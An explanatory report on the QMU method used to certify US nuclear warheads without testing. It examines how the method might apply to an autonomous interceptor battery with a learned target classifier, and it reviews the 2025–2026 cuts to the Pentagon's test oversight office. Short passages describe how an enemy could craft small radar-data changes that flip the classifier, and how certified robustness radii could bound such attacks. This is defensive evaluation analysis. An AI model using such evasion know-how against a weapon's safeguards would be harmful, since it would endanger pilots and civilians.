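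President Trump unsettled the testing policy in autumn 2025 when he directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does that testing, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reported that specialists agreed full US tests would lead other countries to test too, giving them a chance to catch up.

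The United States has signed the treaty banning nuclear explosions but has not ratified it. In May 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, said that a worldwide moratorium still existed in practice but was under strain. That September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests.

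### From stages to margins

The laboratories began developing QMU in 2001, according to Helton's *Quantification of margins and uncertainties*. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON group of scientists who advise the US government, illustrates the basic idea with a car engine. A spark above a certain energy ignites the fuel, and a stronger one makes almost no difference. Below that energy, the engine's output collapses, a drop JASON calls a cliff. An engine that operates far enough from the cliff tolerates small variations in its parts.

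Thermonuclear warheads have a similar cliff. A first nuclear explosion, in the primary, has to release enough energy to set off a second stage. Designers apply QMU to this and other steps as follows:

1. Divide the warhead's operation into stages.
2. Ask a group of experts to draw up a "watch list" of credible ways each stage could fail.
3. For each item, choose a measurable quantity and the range it must stay within, called a performance gate.
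4. Estimate V, the quantity's value at the unfavourable end of normal operation, and T, the threshold it must exceed.
5. Calculate the margin, M = V − T.
6. Estimate how far the true value could fall below V (U₁) and how far the true threshold could lie above T (U₂), then add them to get the uncertainty, U = U₁ + U₂.
7. Check that M/U exceeds 1 by a comfortable amount.

If M/U is greater than 1, the stage works even at the lowest value and highest threshold the experts think credible. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, so their pass mark is 0 instead of 1. Readers therefore have to check which convention a report uses.

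Most of the failure modes that the laboratories presented to JASON had ratios between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so designers changed it, which slightly reduced the ratio for another part. A strength of QMU is that when engineers cannot learn enough about a weakness to rule it out, they can sometimes change the design to increase the margin.

### A worked example

*Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) illustrates the method with an electrical system that must deliver a minimum voltage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detonator needs 20 volts and its firing circuit delivers 28. The margin, M, is 8 volts. The circuit might deliver 3 volts less than estimated, and the detonator might need 2 volts more, so the total uncertainty, U, is 5 volts and M/U is 1.6. Even in the worst case, the circuit delivers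 25 volts to a detonator that needs 22.

But the circuit passed only because the engineers measured it in a warm laboratory and left out the effect of cold, which could take away another 4 volts. Including that effect raises U to 9 and lowers M/U to 0.9. In the worst case, the detonator then needs 22 volts and gets 21.

The verdict also depends on how engineers combine the uncertainties. Eardley and colleagues describe simple addition as the more conservative choice. The usual alternative for independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total because the errors are unlikely to all be large at once.

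| Uncertainties included | M/U with simple addition | M/U with root sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 volts | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3, 2 and 4 volts | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With the cold included, the circuit fails by one rule and passes by the other. Adding the errors would be the better choice if cold also made the detonator harder to set off, because they would then occur together.

Leaving out a source of uncertainty always inflates M/U. A team that searches carelessly for problems can therefore report a higher ratio than one that searches well, so the watch list matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Goodwin and Juzaitis recommend "red teams" that can question every part of a design and do their own analysis.

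### Why M/U is not a probability

The same M/U ratio of 1.6 can correspond to very different failure rates, depending on what U represents. Suppose the errors of 3 and 2 volts are independent and normally distributed. If each figure is one standard deviation, the circuit falls short 1.3% of the time. If each is two standard deviations, it falls short about 5 times in a million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. When the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* appeared, the laboratories had no common rule on whether U should represent one standard deviation or two.

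The chance that a value falls below its threshold also depends on the shape of its error distribution, as simulated failure rates do. If the errors follow a bell curve, a value three standard deviations above its threshold falls short about 0.13% of the time. If they follow a heavy-tailed Lorentzian curve, a value three half-widths above its threshold falls short about 10% of the time. Eardley and colleagues note that the laboratories estimate these shapes for nuclear components from simulation and expert judgment because they have too few data to determine them.

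U also combines variation between devices with uncertainty that applies to all of them. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with two invented weapons. Loose manufacturing makes 10% of the first type fail. Copies of the second type are nearly identical, but scientists are unsure of a property of the material and see a 10% chance that every copy will fail. Using two weapons of the first type raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 99%. With the second type, the chance stays at 90% however many the military uses. A commander deciding whether to fire two interceptors at one target would need to know which case applied, which M/U alone does not show.

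The council therefore suggested reporting the probability of each possible failure rate. The first weapon's failure rate is almost certainly 10%, while the second's has a 90% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being 100%. Pilch and colleagues likewise want analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and object that a ratio hides how analysts arrived at U. They insist that QMU is a way of informing a decision, not "a number or a set of numbers". They report that Sharp and Wood-Schultz, who wrote an early account of the method in 2003, also wanted decision-makers to consider judgment and gaps in knowledge alongside the ratios.

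Most of the margins come from simulation, and the National Research Council also found weaknesses in the simulation codes. The codes contained four adjustable "knobs" that stood in for physics nobody fully understood. Scientists often set the knobs to fit a chosen set of data, then estimated a code's error by comparing its results with old tests. If the same tests were used to set the knobs, the comparison would break the Pentagon's rule against validating a simulation with data used to tune it.

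The council still judged QMU "sound and valuable", mainly because it made the laboratories quantify their uncertainties and spend money on the largest ones. The council also found the list of gates incomplete. GAO had asked for one agreed technical description of the method and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

### The nuclear case and the interceptor battery

There seems to be no public record of anyone using QMU to certify an autonomous weapon, or of a detailed proposal to do so. The general approach can transfer between fields, since Pilch and colleagues drew on risk studies of nuclear reactors and waste repositories. But reactors and repositories, like warheads, are physical systems without learned software, and the interceptor battery lacks much of what makes the method workable for warheads.

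| | Nuclear warhead | Interceptor battery |
|---|---|---|
| Past tests | About 1,200 US explosions | A few dozen live trials |
| Physics | Same laws in every test | Covers the radar and missile, but not the classifier's decisions |
| Design | Fixed, apart from ageing and refurbishment | Software may change several times a year |
| Thresholds | Designers know roughly where many of them are | Known for range and time, unknown for the classifier |
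| Opponent | Cannot act inside the explosion | Chooses much of what the software receives |
| New trials of the whole weapon | None since 1992 | Possible in small numbers |

The archive of nuclear tests is large, but only a small fraction of it bears directly on any one warhead, and instruments mostly recorded overall results such as the yield. Eardley and colleagues thought the archive held too little data for confident statistics, and would still hold too little even if testing resumed. The interceptor's testers are better off in this respect because they can still fire the complete weapon and choose what to measure.

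The archive does show how often the experts were wrong. Eardley and colleagues estimated from informal conversations that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 tests (2%) confounded the people who planned them. They proposed that a historian determine and publish the true figure so that outsiders could judge the experts' credibility. As a warning, they cited NASA's claim that the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash was 1 in 100,000, when the actual rate was 1–2%.

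Weapon testers could build a similar record from the predictions they make before live trials. One weapon's trials would be too few to show that surprises are rare, but testing organisations could pool results from many weapons to learn how far to trust their watch lists.

Old tests remain relevant when the design is fixed. The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that designers could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" to tested ones, ideally between two of them, and had margin-to-uncertainty ratios above about 3. But the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. Closeness is even harder to judge for the battery, because a small software update can change the classifier's decisions in cases engineers would not think to check.

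Eardley and colleagues also thought that worries about unknown failure modes should not paralyse the nuclear programme, because experienced designers understood nearly everything about their weapons at least qualitatively. Decades of explosions, including failures, supported that confidence, but nobody has comparable experience with autonomous weapons in war.

### Gates that suit an autonomous weapon

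QMU suits the parts of the battery that physics governs. The missile's fuze needs a minimum voltage, like the circuit in the worked example, and engineers can test hundreds of fuzes on a bench. The radar must detect a target beyond some minimum range, which engineers can calculate and check in live trials.

The method also suits reaction time. Suppose the radar detects a cruise missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, and the battery must stop it at least 3 kilometres from the base. The missile covers the 12 kilometres in between in 48 seconds. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it, which leaves 38 seconds for the battery to classify the target and launch. If this takes 20 seconds, the margin M is 18 seconds. Detecting the missile 2 kilometres late would take away 8 seconds, and a busy computer could delay the launch by another 4. The uncertainty U is therefore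 12 seconds, and M/U is 1.5.

An attacker flying at 300 metres per second leaves only 30 seconds to classify and launch. The margin falls to 10 seconds and U falls to about 10.7 seconds, so the ratio of margin to U is 0.9 and the battery fails the gate. A taller radar mast that extends detection to 18 kilometres would raise the ratio to 1.9. The enemy affects this calculation only through the missile's speed, which engineers can treat as a range of values. As with validation by parts, the battery would still need trials of the whole chain.

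A battery could pass every one of these gates and still shoot down a friendly jet, because the gates test only whether the weapon can destroy what it fires at. Good range, quick reactions and a reliable fuze would make that mistake deadlier, so mistaken launches need their own gate. Nuclear designers have such a gate, called one-point safety, which guards against a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Still, the National Research Council observed that QMU work had focused on reliability and would eventually have to address safety.

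### Classifiers and hidden cliffs

An obvious safety gate for the battery would use the hostility score. Suppose the software launches at any object that scores above 0.8, and a friendly jet scores 0.3, varying by no more than 0.1 in repeated trials. The margin M is 0.5 and the uncertainty U appears to be 0.1, so M/U is 5, which would be a good result for a warhead.

The ratio is misleading because it measures the distance to the threshold in units of score, rather than by how much the radar data would have to change for the score to cross 0.8. Testers can reduce an engine's spark energy in steps to find where ignition fails. But a learned classifier may take in thousands of numbers, and a tiny change to the right combination of them can turn a confident "harmless" into a confident "hostile". Ordinary trials vary the input in only a few of the possible ways, so they may miss such a change.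 If the engineers cannot rule out a score of 1.0, the defensible value of U is 0.7 and M/U is 0.7.

More trials near the jet's usual flight path would not solve this, because an enemy would search for the disturbance that raises the score.

### Robustness radii as margins

Computer scientists can sometimes calculate a certified robustness radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter a classifier's decision. This radius is a promising candidate for the missing margin because the radar data must be at least this far from any point where the decision changes.

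One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing. The computer makes many copies of a radar track, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and lets the classifier label them all. The battery then uses the most common label. If "harmless" wins with a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half, the radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a share p of its values below it. R limits the total size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. With σ = 0.5, and "harmless" as the label for every copy, the zero-failure formula gives these radii at 95% confidence:

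| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 2.26 |

Engineers can take R, here 1.37, as the margin M. If real echoes from the jet could differ from the recorded one by up to 0.9, then U is 0.9 and M/U is about 1.5. The calculation uses the battery's real software, so no simulator error enters M. Unlike an average over random disturbances, it covers every change smaller than R, including one designed by an enemy.

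The difficulty is then in estimating U, because engineers need to know how far jamming, rain or an unfamiliar antenna could shift the radar data. Their evidence again comes from a few live trials and a simulation. The distance measure can also correspond poorly to what happens in the air. A drone flying close behind the jet may look like a minor change to someone watching the sky but alter the radar track by far more than 1.37.

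A decision with a large radius is stable but can still be wrong. If hills garble the jet's identification signal, the classifier might wrongly call the jet hostile with a radius of 2. More noise can increase the radius, but it also blurs details the classifier needs to tell a jet from a missile. Nuclear designers face a similar trade-off, since a change that makes the primary more powerful can reduce the margin for one-point safety.

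Each radius also applies to only one track, and the next aircraft may have a smaller one. Testers could calculate radii for friendly aircraft that pass the base in peacetime. If 3,000 independent tracks all received the label "harmless" with a radius larger than U, at most 0.1% of such traffic would have a smaller radius or the wrong label. Each radius would need a stricter confidence level than 95%, or some of the 3,000 would probably be too large. Peacetime logs alone show only how the battery treats undisturbed aircraft, while the radii would also cover the same aircraft under any disturbance no larger than U.

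The battery could also calculate a radius before each launch and refer the decision to its operator whenever the radius for the label "hostile" was small. That would use up part of the reaction-time margin. If the classifier takes a millisecond per copy on one processor, 1,000 copies take a second, and a million take about 17 minutes.

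## Who accepts the remaining risk

However engineers calculate a margin or an upper bound, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official who accredits the interceptor simulation makes that decision on behalf of other people, and will probably never fly past the battery or sleep at the base it defends. If the official accredits a simulation that misses a fault, a friendly pilot may die. Rejecting a sound simulation may leave the base without the interceptor for another year.

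The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires estimates of uncertainty so that decision-makers can "fully understand the risk accepted" when they rely on simulation. But no single person accepts all of that risk. The operational test agency accredits the simulation, and a more senior official later approves the weapon. The agency may expect later reviewers to catch its mistakes, while the senior official may assume that an accredited simulation gives the correct failure rate.

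### Incentives and safeguards

| Who | Part in the decision | Likely pressure | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Often owns the model | Sell the weapon and protect its software | Contract terms that give the government access |
| Programme manager | Funds validation and schedules trials | Stay on time and within budget | DOT&E approves the simulation strategy |
| Operational test agency | Accredits the simulation | Finish a test of a weapon its own service wants | Early acceptability criteria and DOT&E's own analysis |
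| DOT&E | Reviews the evidence | Avoid conflict with the defense secretary, who can cut its staff | Legal duty to report to Congress |
| Senior acquisition official | Approves production or fielding | Deliver the weapon quickly | Congress receives DOT&E's report |

These pressures come from each party's position and do not imply bad faith.

The government can bargain for access to the manufacturer's model most easily while companies are still competing for the contract, because afterwards only one company can supply it. The Department of Defense therefore wants an early version of the test strategy to shape the request for bids. The contract should secure both access to the model and the company's help improving it as new data arrive.

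The law limits manufacturers' part in operational tests to stop them from influencing the outcome, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight. Simulation partly weakens this protection because, when simulated engagements replace live ones, the manufacturer's own model of its weapon may produce some of the evidence.

The programme manager appoints the expert who leads the simulation working group and keeps track of the simulation's known faults. Cancelling a live trial saves money immediately, and can also make an inaccurate simulation more likely to pass the usual statistical tests. DOT&E can object when it reviews the plans, provided its staff can tell how many live trials are needed to check the simulation against.

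The operational test agency may be unable to finish its own test without an accredited simulation. Under its earlier guidance, DOT&E had to agree to the accreditation plan before the agency carried it out. The 2024 manual does not mention such agreement.

For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E also controls waivers and other exceptions to the manual. The manual does not name an independent test office to do this for other programmes.

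The final decision need not follow the testers' advice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires the undersecretary for acquisition to consider test reports when deciding on a programme. Full-rate production must wait until Congress has DOT&E's report, but POGO notes that the defense secretary can then proceed even if the report describes serious deficiencies. There is a good case for this, because somebody has to weigh a weapon's faults against the danger of not having it, though that official can weigh only the faults that testers have found and reported.

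### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 positions were filled. By January 2026 the office had 45 positions, but the recovery was uneven. According to GAO, the land warfare group went from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5, while the cyber group went from 10 to 5 and back up to 9.

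DOT&E also lost two directorates, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. One covered subjects including missile defence and the other covered emerging technologies, so both were relevant to an interceptor with learned software.

In its June 2026 review, GAO found that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They identified gaps in expertise, especially in electronic warfare. An officer without that background can check that a validation report is complete but may not notice an error in its jamming model.

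The department also stopped a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed DOT&E's test data. This disrupted the staff's access to the data for about two months. The reorganisation eliminated the senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals. Without them, the office has less standing in a dispute with a military service over whether a simulation is good enough.

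Hegseth's memo said that some of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law, and that they were slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. It forecast savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he argued more broadly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit, because a base without an interceptor is in danger while testing continues. But a fault that causes mistaken launches becomes an operational risk as soon as a crew switches the battery on.

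Congress has since required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the analysis behind the savings estimate (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). DOT&E owed Congress a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing but had not submitted it by May 2026.

GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault DOT&E missed because of the cuts. Little more than a year had passed since the cuts, a short time for such a fault to appear. GAO's evidence of a higher risk came largely from DOT&E staff, who know the work well but have an interest in preserving it. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it made no formal recommendations.

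### How many programmes DOT&E oversees

Published counts of the programmes on DOT&E's oversight list differ because they measure different things:

| Source | Before | After | Programmes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 | All programmes on the list |
| POGO | 251 in May 2025 | 152 in August 2025 | Those marked for operational testing |

DOT&E stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's XM7 rifle but continued to oversee its live-fire testing. The rifle therefore dropped out of POGO's count but would still belong in GAO's. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number of programmes before the removals, but GAO's table shows 173 remaining afterwards.

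The list had held between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the previous four fiscal years. The staff cuts may not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Those decisions are harder to assess, because an understaffed office has a reason to reach that conclusion.

If the interceptor left the list, its simulation would still need accreditation, but DOT&E would no longer have to check the work or control waivers.

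### The removal of public reports

DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026, according to POGO. Defense News reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection, but POGO could still reach the files through their old addresses on 17 August.

The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture." One official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. The concern is plausible, because facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a pattern when combined. But it is a stronger argument for withholding future reports than for removing old ones. Hiding the old reports now protects very little, because foreign governments have had years to copy them and POGO has republished them.

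One law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that anyone may distribute. Another requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law.

Outsiders could learn from the annual reports about the F-35 simulator's open faults and the gaps in the missile-defence simulations. An announcement that a simulation has passed accreditation would not reveal such problems.

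### Faster acquisition and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The middle tier of acquisition lets the services build prototypes and field weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 efforts. Action officers told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but GAO did not report that any service had done so.

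The accreditation manual applies to every standard acquisition route, so a service that bought the interceptor through the middle tier would still need its test agency to accredit the simulation. But about six in seven middle-tier efforts are outside DOT&E's oversight, and for those DOT&E does not have to check the agency's work.

DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* accepts that testing needs a "new sense of urgency" to keep up with technologies such as autonomy and AI. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, warns that the services' reforms to requirements and portfolio management risk missing their goals, so reform may not deliver the promised speed.

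A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who accredits simulations of autonomous weapons. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to address an acquisition system that was not keeping pace with technology. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, wants to give front-line troops money and let them decide what to buy. The team will judge success by how quickly a solution to a battlefield problem reaches the field, though its leaders add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision."

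*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a goal for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The team planned to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

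None of these accounts mentions testing or accreditation. Under current rules, the head of a combatant command or a service works through a designated operational test agency. If the new command bought weapons, it might use a service's existing agency or designate its own. Designating its own would put the buyer, the user and the accreditor under one commander, whose success would depend on speed.

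Front-line users would have a strong reason to reject an interceptor that failed to stop missiles, because their own lives would depend on it. They might be less alert to mistaken launches, whose victims could be civilians or pilots from another service. DOT&E could add the command's weapons to its oversight list, but it would need enough staff to examine them.

### What an outsider needs to see

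The government requires a good deal of internal disclosure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires the records to include the intended use, the acceptability criteria, and the sources and dates of the data. Officials must share the results with other agencies and organisations outside government "as applicable". The validation and accreditation reports described earlier also cover the simulation's limitations and uncertainty.

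To check a claim about the interceptor's mistaken launches, an outsider would also want to know:

- which live trials the engineers used to tune the simulation and which they kept for validation
- how many series of runs the team abandoned before the runs for record
- which results each known fault could change
- which enemy tactics the team simulated and which it left out
- whether DOT&E granted a waiver, and whether any specialist objected to the accreditation.

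The rules do not explicitly require a report to separate tuning trials from validation trials, count abandoned runs or record objections. Adding these items would take little work, since the team should already have the information.

Publishing a report that reveals a weakness, such as vulnerability to drones that follow friendly jets, would help readers judge the accreditation, but it would also show an enemy how to attack. The Department of Defense requires officials to protect such reports throughout the life of the programme.

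An unclassified summary could still give the number of live trials, how many were used for tuning, the number of open faults and any waiver. It could also give the upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from live trials alone. These figures would show how strong the evidence is without revealing how to defeat the battery. For the rest, the public depends on people with security clearances at DOT&E, at GAO and in Congress. GAO found that DOT&E's staff had lost some of the secure workspace they need for classified material.
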